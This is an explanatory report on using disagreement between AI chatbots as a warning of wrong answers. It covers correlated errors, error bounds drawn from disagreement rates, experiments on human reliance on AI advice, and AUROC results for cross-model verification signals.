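# Disagreement among AI systems as a warning of uncertainty

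## What does it mean for AI systems to disagree, and what is a user meant to learn from it?

AI systems disagree when their answers to the same question cannot all be right. Computer scientists measure this disagreement to estimate how far they can trust a model's answer, and psychologists and interface designers study what people do when they see it. Disagreement is appealing as a warning partly because a non-expert, meaning here a user who cannot check an answer from their own knowledge of the subject, can usually still see that two answers conflict.

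In September 2026, Tom's Guide asked three chatbots to name the newest iPhone that Apple had released, for its article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* ChatGPT and Gemini listed the iPhone 18 Pro, the larger Pro Max and a folding model, the Duo, while Claude gave the iPhone 17 series. A user who doesn't follow phones and has asked ChatGPT and Claude can conclude that at least one answer is wrong, as long as she knows that the question has only one right answer. She can't tell which one is wrong, and both might be, since both could be out of date.

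ChatGPT was right, so the disagreement was a useful warning if she had asked Claude first. If she had asked ChatGPT first, it was a false alarm, meaning a disagreement that arises even though the user's first answer is right. The two situations look the same to her.

Agreement among AI systems tells a user less than she might think, because models make correlated errors: they get the same questions wrong more often than they would by chance, often with the same wrong answer. When Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, tested AI search tools for the British consumer organisation Which? in September 2025, all of them stated that compensation for a cancelled flight depends on the airline being at fault, but an airline that claims extraordinary circumstances has to prove them. A user who compared the tools on that point would have seen no disagreement to warn her of the mistake, which makes it a missed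 error.

Disagreement among AI systems may be a useful warning even if it is imperfect, because a single answer gives the user little to go on. For the report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The charity's chief executive, Chris Morris, complained that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether their answers were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

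### Where differing outputs come from

The simplest way to get disagreement is to ask one model the same question twice. A language model computes probabilities for what should come next in a text, and a chatbot normally draws from those probabilities at random, so its answers can differ. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Which country has the highest life expectancy?", to which ChatGPT sometimes answered Japan and sometimes Hong Kong (the correct answer for 2023).

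Asking one model the same question repeatedly shows how random that model's answers are. To measure this, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sample several responses, score every pair for similarity of meaning, and subtract the average score from 1. Suppose six of ten responses name Japan and four name Hong Kong, and a pair scores 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Two responses picked at random match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the model's variability is 0.48. If all ten responses give the same answer, the variability is 0.

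This quantity is called aleatoric uncertainty, which here means how unpredictable one particular model's response is. A value of 0 means that the model always gives the same answer, but that answer may still be wrong. In its account of the method, MIT News describes asking a model the same question repeatedly as a way to measure its self-confidence, and notes that even a very good model might be confidently wrong.

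Comparing separately built models can expose gaps in a model's knowledge that asking it the same question repeatedly tends to miss. In the iPhone example, a model whose training data ends before a product launch, and whose web search doesn't make up for that, may well name last year's phone every time. A model with later data or better search may not have the same gap.

To put a number on this, Hamidieh and colleagues start from an ideal model, one whose responses follow the true distribution of responses to the question. The further a real model's responses lie from the ideal model's, beyond what its own randomness explains, the greater its *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether this was the right model to ask. Nobody has the ideal model, so they substitute a set of other plausible models and average over them:

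- Total uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between the model's responses and the other models' responses.
- Epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − the model's own variability.

Suppose model A answers Japan ten times out of ten and model B answers Hong Kong ten times out of ten. Each has a variability of 0 and the similarity between them is 0, so total uncertainty is 1 and all of it is epistemic. Now suppose both models split 60/40 between the two answers, favoring the same one. A user who asks each model once will get conflicting answers 48% of the time, but the epistemic part is 0 because the models have the same tendencies and conflict only by chance. To tell these two cases apart, she would have to ask each model several times.

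The calculation measures distance from other models, which reflects distance from the truth only insofar as those models are, on average, a fair stand-in for it. In the illustration that opens the paper by Hamidieh and colleagues, two models consistently give different answers, and both are wrong. The measure is correctly high in this case, but a user who responded by picking one of the two answers would still have been wrong.

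Another source is an ensemble, a set of models assembled so that their outputs can be read as a group. The classical method is to train one design several times from different random starting points. The outputs are often numbers, and the user may then see only the ensemble spread, which is how widely the outputs vary on one question. Five models might value a house at 240, 245, 250, 255 and 260 thousand pounds, or at 150, 200, 250, 300 and 350 thousand. The average is 250 thousand in both cases, so a user who saw only the average would miss that the second valuation is much less certain.

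How much a user can learn from the spread depends on which models are in the ensemble. If they are near-copies, such as one model with a little noise added, their outputs will lie close together even where the underlying model is badly wrong. To avoid this, an ensemble can consist of separately built models, as in Hamidieh and colleagues' set, which drew on five vendors. They also chose models of similar size (7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training) and performance because they weighted each one equally, which makes sense only if the models deserve roughly equal credence.

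Outside the laboratory, a user rarely knows why two AI answers disagree. Google makes both the Gemini chatbot and the AI Overviews in its search results, yet Laughlin found that on a question about slow broadband, Gemini included a caveat that the Overviews missed. The two systems may differ, or the answers may have varied by chance, and one answer from each isn't enough to tell which.

### Real and apparent contradictions

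Full Fact counts a chatbot as consistent if it gives "materially the same answer" over time and across different phrasings. The main difficulty is deciding which differences are material. Lee and colleagues sorted the differences between pairs of ChatGPT answers into five types, from a different main answer to a paraphrase. Only a different main answer counts as disagreement here. Two answers that reach the same conclusion do not disagree, even if one gives twice as many supporting details. Two different lists in reply to "What are some cities that get more rainfall than Seattle?", a question from Lee and colleagues' material, do not disagree either, since both could be right without sharing a city. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their own measure, that a difference in meaning need not signal uncertainty when a question has several distinct correct answers.

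Some answers conflict only because the question left something out. In a 2026 test of personal finance questions, Which? asked chatbots about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without saying that the user was in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. The two statements seem to conflict because they describe different countries. The same can happen within the UK, whose four nations have different rules on some of the subjects that Full Fact tested.

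An outdated answer does disagree with a current one. According to TRT Haber, some chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Both figures were correct at some point, but someone who asks what the payment is wants the current one. To tell whether two answers disagree, a user can check whether both could be true for the same place and date. By this standard, even the life expectancy example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the right answer depends on the year and on whether Hong Kong counts as a country.

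Some real contradictions are easy to overlook. Laughlin's test included the question "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" (an Isa is a British tax-free savings account, and the allowance was £20,000). ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing the £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. A user who compared only the investment tips could miss that the answers disagreed about the allowance. A user might also mistake a small numerical difference between answers for rounding. On 4 August 2026, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached the UK by small boat in the first half of the year. This was too high by one day's arrivals, because Gemini had subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that also included 1 August.

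### How researchers measure what people do with AI advice

Most experiments on people and AI advice use the judge-advisor procedure, in which a person answers a question, sees advice and then gives a final answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of someone, chose between two possible predictions about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read an AI's prediction with an explanation, or several AIs' predictions one after another, before predicting and rating their confidence again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers, and in 20 of them participants give a first answer before seeing the advice.

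Because the researcher knows the right answer, the two answers from each participant show what the advice did. Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Here is how that works for someone who has to state the Isa allowance, £20,000, and whose first answer differs from the AI's:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
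|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £25,000 | £25,000 | Over-reliance |
| £20,000 | £25,000 | £20,000 | Rightly rejects wrong advice |
| £25,000 | £20,000 | £25,000 | Under-reliance |
| £25,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | Rightly follows correct advice |

Both terms describe behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust, since someone can distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice, perhaps to save time.

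Researchers disagree about whether it counts as over-reliance when a person and an AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it. On the traditional view that Raees and Papangelis describe, it does. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a newer view, that the case shows nothing about reliance because the person would have given the same answer without advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this newer view into its definition of the level of reliance, which is the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one.

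The switch fraction follows the same reasoning. It is the share of cases in which a person who first differed from the AI changes to its answer. If someone answers 100 yes/no questions, differs from the AI on 40 and changes to its answer on 10 of those, the switch fraction is 25%. Her final answers nevertheless match the AI's on 70 questions, assuming that she leaves the other 60 alone, and a reader who saw only the 70% would think her far more pliable than she is. (Some authors use the term more loosely, for how often people change their answer at all, so figures from different experiments are not always comparable.)

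A switch fraction doesn't show whether people were right to switch. Suppose the AI was right on 30 of those 40 questions and wrong on 10. If one person switches on ten questions the AI got right and another switches on the ten it got wrong, both have a switch fraction of 25%, but the second has over-relied on the AI at every opportunity.

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A person who claims 80% confidence on each of 50 questions is well calibrated if they get 40 right and badly overconfident if they get 25 right. The idea also applies to machines, and Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes researchers asking people and four language models to state their confidence on tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting American football results. Ratings from 1 to 7 measure calibration less precisely, because a 6 does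 not translate into a percentage, but they can still show whether people feel surer when they are right. Confidence matters for disagreement because a user who sees two chatbots conflict might become less sure of her answer and go and check it without switching, and the switch fraction would then record no effect.

The judge-advisor procedure fits chatbots imperfectly. Ibrahim and colleagues object that it needs a clean separation between the person's contribution and the AI's, while a real conversation goes back and forth. They also object that a long answer can be partly right, so a user may accept one claim in it and reject another. The switch fraction concerns disagreement between a person and an AI, while this report is about disagreement between AIs. If two AIs disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must agree with the person's first answer, so "switching to the AI's answer" has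 no clear meaning until the researcher specifies which AI. Many non-experts would also have had no first answer if the experiment had not required one.

Two separate questions remain. Does disagreement between AI systems mark wrong answers, or do the models share too many errors and raise too many false alarms? And when people see a disagreement, do they drop or check the wrong answers without also abandoning the right ones?

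## Why can disagreement say more than agreement?

If two AI systems give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they give the same answer, they might both be right or have made the same mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) makes this point about test takers in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. Two who disagree can't both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every question, an observer can't rule out any score.

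But this is a fact about the pair of answers, and a user mostly cares about the one she was about to act on. Disagreement is evidence, but not proof, that her answer is wrong. Whether it is stronger evidence than agreement depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

### What a disagreement rate implies about error

Suppose two models answer 100 questions and disagree on 30. Each of those 30 questions has at least one wrong answer, so the models have made at least 30 errors between them, and one of them has made at least 15. In general:

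- Disagreement rate ≤ error rate of model A + error rate of model B.
- The less accurate model's error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate.

In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, Jiang and Baek (2022) derive this bound from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Here the direct route runs from A's answer to B's answer, and the detour passes through the correct answer. Using the bound doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers.

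Agreement gives no matching upper limit on error. If two models give the same answers to 100 questions, each might have made anywhere from 0 to 100 errors. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation* (2004), mention the extreme case of a learning algorithm that gives the same output for every input. Two models it produced would never disagree, but they would be right only when that output happened to be correct.

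Madani and colleagues also derived a tighter lower bound for a special case: yes/no questions, and two models that come from the same training procedure but learn from separate samples of data. On any particular question, both models then have the same chance of being wrong, which we can call p. They disagree if one is wrong and the other is right, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all the questions gives

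average error rate ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2,

where d is the disagreement rate. If the models disagree on 32% of questions, their average error rate is at least 20%, while the simple bound gives only 16%. The same algebra produces an upper limit, but it is 80% in this case and never falls below 50%, so it is rarely any use.

The true error rate equals this lower bound only if every question is equally hard for the models. If errors concentrate on particular questions, the models tend to make them together and the true rate is higher. Madani and colleagues saw this when they trained pairs of classifiers (models that sort items into categories), for example to separate baseball newsgroup posts from hockey ones. With randomly chosen training examples, their estimate was too low on every dataset, even though they replaced it with the training error rate whenever that was higher.

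A lower bound on errors is still enough for an alarm. Suppose a company requires each of two AI graders to be right on at least 90% of 20 tasks. If both meet this standard, each makes at most two errors, so they disagree on at most four tasks. If they disagree on five, at least one has missed the standard. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, builds alarms of this kind for language models that grade other models, using only counts of their responses. These alarms never go off when every grader meets the standard. But an alarm may go off even if the grader the company relies on meets the standard, and the graders may agree on many wrong grades without setting off an alarm.

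### A worked example

To illustrate what disagreement implies about a single answer, suppose models A and B each answer the same 750 four-option questions, and each gets 600 right (80%). A user asks A first and then checks with B.

Suppose first that the errors are independent, so that B is no more likely to be wrong when A is wrong. B then also misses 30 of the 150 questions that A misses. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, B picks the same wrong option as A on 10 of those 30.

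Now suppose that the models make correlated errors. Both are wrong on 90 questions (12%), and they give the same wrong answer on 54 of them (60%). In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also measured about 60% on a large set of four-option questions. This 12% overlap in errors corresponds to an error correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the models are always wrong together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies.

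| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 480 | 540 |
| Only A right | 120 | 60 |
| Only B right | 120 | 60 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 54 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 36 |
| Chance that A is right if B agrees | 98% | 91% |
| Chance that A is right if B disagrees | 46% | 38% |
| Share of A's errors that disagreement flags | 93% | 64% |

The last three rows follow from the counts. With independent errors, for instance, the models agree on 490 questions and are right on 480 of those (98%). They disagree on 260, and A is right on 120 of those (46%).

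The models with correlated errors agree on 79% of questions, compared with 65% for the models with independent errors, but they are no more accurate. A user who judged the models by how often they agreed would therefore trust the worse pair more, and would miss 54 errors instead of 10.

Correlated errors also loosen the bound from the previous section. With independent errors, the disagreement rate of 34.7% implies that at least one model errs on 17.3% of questions or more, not far below the true 20%. With correlated errors, the disagreement rate is 20.8% and the bound is only 10.4%.

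### When disagreement is the stronger evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another. Here it compares how often B agrees with A when A is right with how often B agrees with A when A is wrong.

If A and B make errors independently, B agrees with A on 480 of the 600 questions that A gets right (80%) and on 10 of the 150 that A gets wrong (6.7%). Agreement is therefore 12 times as likely when A is right as when A is wrong. B disagrees on 93.3% of the questions that A gets wrong and 20% of those that A gets right, so disagreement is about 4.7 times as likely when A is wrong as when A is right, which makes it weaker evidence than agreement.

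With correlated errors, B agrees with A on 90% of the questions that A gets right and 36% of those that A gets wrong, so agreement is only 2.5 times as likely when A is right as when A is wrong. Disagreement is now the stronger evidence, because it is 6.4 times as likely when A is wrong as when A is right (64% versus 10%).

Multiplying the user's initial odds by these ratios gives the percentages in the table. Before she hears from B, the odds that A is right are 4 to 1. With correlated errors, agreement raises them to 10 to 1 (91%), and disagreement lowers them to 4 to 6.4 (38%).

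So it is not a law of logic that disagreement tells a user more about her answer than agreement does. It depends on two rates:

- The missed-error rate, m: how often B repeats A's answer when A is wrong.
- The false-alarm rate, f: how often B contradicts A when A is right.

Let f be the chance that the systems disagree when A is right, and m the chance that they agree when A is wrong. Agreement then favors "right" by a factor of (1 − f)/m, and disagreement favors "wrong" by a factor of (1 − m)/f. As long as agreement counts in A's favor, disagreement is the stronger evidence exactly when m is greater than f. In the example, agreement is stronger evidence if errors are independent (m = 6.7%, f = 20%), but disagreement is stronger if they are correlated (m = 36%, f = 10%).

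Disagreement can be more informative than agreement only if the models' errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, B is wrong equally often whether A is right or wrong. When A is right, any error by B produces a false alarm. When A is wrong, an error by B produces a missed error only if B picks the same wrong answer. So m can't be greater than f. The two are equal on yes/no questions, where two wrong answers always match. For example, if both models are right 80% of the time, agreement and disagreement each have a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1.

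A small correlation between the models' errors is enough to make disagreement stronger evidence than agreement. If the models still give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, this happens once they are both wrong on 45 of the 750 questions, compared with the 30 expected by chance.

Correlated errors can make a disagreement stronger evidence that A is wrong, while leaving more of A's errors undetected. Suppose the user looks up the right answer whenever A and B disagree. With independent errors, she looks up 260 answers and finds 140 of A's 150 errors. With correlated errors, she looks up 156 answers and finds 96. The share of lookups that reveal an error rises from 54% to 62%, but the number of errors she misses rises from 10 to 54.

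### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Since agreement rates are easy to observe and error rates usually aren't, researchers have tried to calculate the second from the first. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), start from an identity for yes/no questions:

agreement rate = 1 − A's error rate − B's error rate + 2 × the rate at which both are wrong.

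An observer sees only the left-hand side, so there is one equation with three unknowns. If the errors are independent, the rate at which both models are wrong is the product of their error rates. Adding a third model then gives three equations whose only unknowns are the three error rates. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If the errors are independent and every model does better than chance, the error rates must be 10%, 20% and 30%.

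The condition that the models do better than chance matters because three models with error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would agree as often as three with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. An observer can't tell from agreement rates alone whether models are mostly right or mostly wrong in the same way, so the observer has to assume they are mostly right.

Platanios and colleagues acknowledge that models' errors are not independent in most practical applications. Three models that make exactly the same errors always agree, so the equations would give them error rates of zero.

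Platanios and colleagues also developed a method for handling dependent errors. It searches for the error rates that fit the observed agreement while keeping the errors as independent as possible. Its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates in two domains, one of which involved a system that sorted noun phrases into categories such as fruit or city. The method would still underestimate the error rates of models that share most of their errors, because it favors accuracy over shared errors as the explanation for their frequent agreement.

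In one case, disagreement estimates error directly. Jiang and Baek describe training the same image-recognition network twice on the same data, changing only the random choices made by the training program. The two networks disagreed on new images about as often as each of them was wrong. This was surprising because the bound allows any disagreement rate from zero to twice the average error rate.

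The proposed explanation is calibration. When 80% of training runs label each image in a group "cat" and 20% label it "dog", 80% of those images really are cats if the runs as a group are well calibrated. Two runs picked at random disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. One run picked at random is wrong if it labels a cat "dog" (0.2 × 0.8) or a dog "cat" (0.8 × 0.2), which also adds up to 32%.

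The correlated models in the worked example also happen to disagree about as often as they err, with a disagreement rate of 20.8% and an error rate of 20%. But a user couldn't know that from the disagreement rate alone. She would need evidence that the models were calibrated as a group, which requires comparing their answers with the right ones. When Jiang and Baek trained networks on one kind of image and tested them on another, such as photographs and then sketches, the disagreement rate roughly matched the error rate for many of these pairings but not all.

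### Why disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong

Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. In the worked example with independent errors, the models disagree on 260 questions: A is right on 120, B is right on 120, and neither is right on 20. With correlated errors, neither is right on 36 of the 156 disagreements, or 23%. In either case, a user who switched to B's answer whenever it conflicted with A's would be right no more often, because she would lose as many right answers as she gained.

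She could do better if she knew that one model was more accurate. If A is right 90% of the time and B 70%, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options, A is right in 75% of their disagreements and B in 19%. But she can't get those accuracy rates from the disagreement.

In N-version programming, a method for building highly reliable software, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority's output when the programs differ. Knight and Leveson explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that the gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) credits their experiment with debunking the assumption that they do, but notes that extra versions still bring some improvement. A majority of AI models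 can also be wrong together, because their failures are not necessarily independent.

An early machine learning method avoided the problem by asking someone who knew the answer. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky train a committee of models on the same examples and look for a new question that splits the committee in half. They then ask a "teacher" for the right answer and train the committee again.

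They illustrate this with a guessing game. The teacher has a hidden number between 0 and 1, and each model holds a guess that fits everything the teacher has revealed so far. If the models know that the number lies between 0.4 and 0.6, they all agree that it is below 0.8, so asking about 0.8 would teach them nothing. They may disagree about whether it is above 0.5, and the teacher's answer to that question would halve the remaining range. With questions chosen this way, the models' error falls exponentially as the number of questions grows, much faster than with random questions.

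Even in this simple game, agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer. If the hidden number is 0.42 and two models' estimates are 0.50 and 0.55, both will wrongly place it above 0.45. When the models disagree, Seung and colleagues learn only which question to ask. The right answer still has to come from the teacher, and a non-expert comparing two chatbots has no teacher at hand.

### When conflicting answers don't imply an error

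All of these results assume that each question has exactly one right answer. Without that assumption, two answers can look incompatible even though neither model has made a mistake.

Some questions have several right answers. Hamidieh and colleagues compared how well their measure of disagreement, described in the previous section, separated wrong answers from right ones on different kinds of task. It worked best on translation and on questions about a conversation, where the models were usually right and gave similar correct answers. It worked worst on summarizing news articles, because an article has many acceptable summaries. Across datasets, the measure worked better when the models' correct answers overlapped more (a correlation of 0.72). Hamidieh and colleagues add that it also works less well when each model is good at different questions, because when one model is right, its answer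 will often conflict with wrong answers from the others. Those conflicts do involve an error, but they are false alarms for anyone who first asked the model that was right.

Other questions are ambiguous, like the travel insurance question that didn't mention the user's country. Researchers who collect human judgments have the same problem. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people who label the same item differently may have interpreted it differently, and that a majority vote can hide this.

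Programs can disagree even when they are all working correctly. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that nobody can guarantee consistent results from programs that compare numbers of limited precision. If a value lies almost exactly on a cutoff of 0.5, one program may calculate 0.4999 and another 0.5001, so one reports that the value is below the cutoff and the other that it is above. Similarly, two chatbots could give someone opposite answers about whether she qualifies for a benefit if her income is very close to the limit.

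Questions of value may have no right answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a study of how language models handle questions without a consensus, includes moral dilemmas in which ethical principles conflict and no answer is clearly right. If one chatbot advises a user to report a friend's minor offense and another advises against it, she learns something useful, that the question is contested, but she can't conclude that either chatbot made an error.

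Agreement isn't much help on questions of judgment either. When two language models graded AI-written literature reviews for *LitReview Arena* (2026), their agreement with each other stayed above 0.7 on every aspect of quality, even those where they matched human experts poorly. The paper attributes this to both models favoring polished writing and giving too little weight to whether the cited literature supported the claims.

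It can be hard to tell whether a question has a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel gives the example of MT-Bench, a dataset in which people judge which of two AI responses is better. Human experts agree with each other on about 80% of these comparisons. If every comparison has a right answer, at least one expert is wrong whenever two disagree, so the experts must be wrong on at least 10% of comparisons on average. If some comparisons have no right answer, part of the disagreement isn't error. The agreement rate doesn't show which is true, so Corrada-Emmanuel has to assume that right answers exist before drawing any conclusion about accuracy.

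Disagreements about facts that change are easier to resolve. An outdated figure is wrong if the user wants the current one, as with the asylum payments. But both answers may be correct for different dates if she hasn't specified one. She can add the date and ask both models again, and if they still conflict, at least one is wrong.

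## How many wrong answers does disagreement between models catch?

In the worked example, where two models are each right 80% of the time, disagreement flagged 93% of model A's errors when the models erred independently, but only 64% when their errors were correlated. To test this with real models, researchers ask them questions with known answers and check how well disagreement separates wrong answers from right ones.

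Studies usually report a score called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the warning is a yes or no, such as "the two models gave different answers", AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers that trigger the warning and the share of right answers that don't. The worked example would score 0.87 with independent errors and 0.77 with correlated ones.

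### Scoring one model's answer with another model

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, set out to catch confident errors, meaning wrong answers that a model produces with high probability, so that its own uncertainty gives no warning. In their illustration, a model asked when the US entered the Second World War confidently answers 1942 (it was 1941). Their method has three steps:

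1. One model, the generator, answers the question.
2. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the generator's answer together. It doesn't write an answer of its own. At each position in the generator's answer, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.
3. A formula turns those probabilities into a warning score.

They tried two formulas. *Cross-model perplexity* looks only at the tokens that the generator actually used:

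perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the verifier's probability for each token in the answer. If the answer is a single token and the verifier gives it a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If the probability is 0.01, the perplexity is 100. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10.

*Cross-model entropy* instead measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability over all possible tokens, averaged over the positions in the answer. Suppose the generator picks option A on a four-option question. If the verifier gives option B 97% and the other three 1% each, the perplexity is 100 but the entropy is only 0.17, because the verifier is nearly certain of a different answer. If the verifier gives every option 25%, the perplexity falls to 4 and the entropy rises to 1.39. Only the first case is a disagreement, but it has the lower entropy. When the answer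 is a single token, cross-model entropy doesn't depend on the generator's answer at all, only on how unsure the verifier is about the question.

Gorbett and Jana paired up seven small models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on up to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TriviaQA has trivia questions (asked with or without a supporting text), and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. These are the average AUROC scores for pairs in which the verifier was more accurate than the generator by over five percentage points:

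| Warning signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Variation among ten samples from the generator | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| The two models' answers differ | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

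Cross-model perplexity helped most on MMLU, where it scored 0.90 for one pair of models while the generator's own entropy scored 0.50, no better than chance. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the generator's own entropy did slightly better than either cross-model formula.

To study confident errors, Gorbett and Jana sorted questions by which of the two models was right. For their MMLU pair, average perplexity was nine times higher when only the generator was wrong than in the other cases, while the generator's own entropy hardly changed. For a TriviaQA pair, perplexity was 18 times higher and entropy 1.6 times higher. On GSM8K, they were only 3 and 1.4 times higher. A few extreme values can greatly raise average perplexity, so I would put more weight on the AUROC scores.

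These comparisons also concern errors that the verifier did not share. If both models have the same misconception, the verifier gives the wrong answer a high probability, so there is no warning. Gorbett and Jana suspect that this happened with two models that were 64% and 65% accurate on TriviaQA with a supporting text. Perplexity scored 0.42 for that pair, worse than chance, while the generator's own entropy scored 0.85. Perplexity can also raise a false alarm if the verifier would have phrased the same right answer differently.

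The last row of the table matters most to a non-expert because it shows the only cross-model signal she can produce herself, by asking another model the same question and seeing whether the answers differ. On average, this signal beat both formulas on all four tests. But the formulas are cheaper for a company checking every answer, since the verifier doesn't have to write anything.

An AUROC of 0.76 on MMLU means the missed-error rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 49 percentage points, close to the 46 in the correlated version of the worked example. On GSM8K they add up to only 20, perhaps because the verifiers were often very accurate there and because two wrong calculations can produce different numbers.

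Showing the second model the first model's answer and asking whether it was correct worked much worse than asking the question afresh. Gorbett and Jana tested a version of this check, using the probability that the second model gave to "Yes", and it scored between 0.51 and 0.60. Their models were small, and larger ones may be better at checking answers.

These results call for caution, partly because the verifier was never less accurate than the generator. In one GSM8K pair, the generator was right 37% of the time and the verifier 90%. Disagreement worked very well as a warning of wrong answers (0.99), but a user with access to that verifier would have done better to use its answer. The result was more encouraging for a pair with accuracies of 84% and 90%, where disagreement still scored 0.92.

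### Adding disagreement to a model's own inconsistency

Hamidieh and colleagues add the two quantities described earlier. The first is how much one model's responses vary, which catches guesses. The second is how much that model disagrees with other models beyond this variability, which is meant to catch fixed misconceptions.

To test this, they pooled ten datasets and selected the 5% of responses with the lowest variability. Even among these, wrong responses disagreed more with other models than right ones did. The gap narrowed as variability rose. An earlier method by Xue and colleagues consults a second model only when the first is moderately inconsistent, so it would skip the errors where a second model helps most.

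Hamidieh and colleagues then compared ten responses from one model with two responses from each of five models, so that the total number of responses was the same. Here are the average AUROC scores on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Own variability | Disagreement beyond it | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation about a text) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
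| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| NQ-open (real search queries) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Disagreement beyond a model's own variability is a weak signal by itself on several of these datasets, but adding it to that variability improved the average score on all of them. The sum, called total uncertainty earlier, is also closest to what a user sees, because asking several chatbots the same question once each gives a rough estimate of it without any calculation.

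The gain was smallest on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with many valid answers. Another possible reason is that its questions target popular misconceptions, which several models may have picked up from similar training data.

The scores can make the gain sound larger than it would be in practice. The five models got about 37 of every 100 HotpotQA questions wrong. If a system withheld the 20 answers with the highest combined score, it would catch about 12 of those errors and withhold 8 right answers. If it ranked answers by the model's own variability instead, it would catch about 10. Each dataset's sample had only 100 questions, so a difference of a few hundredths in AUROC may be noise.

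Asking several models once each worked better than asking one model many times. On TriviaQA, 20 responses from a Llama model gave a score of 0.81, while one response from each of five models gave 0.89. The other four models in the test showed the same pattern. The combined score also helped with larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where results rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now well behind the leading ones.

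Hamidieh and colleagues warn that disagreement will understate uncertainty if all the models have similar training data or designs. The analysis they cite measures how far the models' correct answers overlap, not how often they fail together. Their closest test replaced the other models with copies of the original that had random noise added to the less important parts of their weights. The combined score still sometimes improved on the model's own variability, but by less than it did with separately built models. This supports the earlier point about near-copies, but it does not show how often separately built models make the same mistake.

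### How often models share a wrong answer

When a user checks model A's answers against model B's, the share of A's errors that go unnoticed is how often B is also wrong when A is wrong, multiplied by how often their wrong answers then match. In the correlated version of the worked example, both rates are 60%, so the user misses 36% of A's errors.

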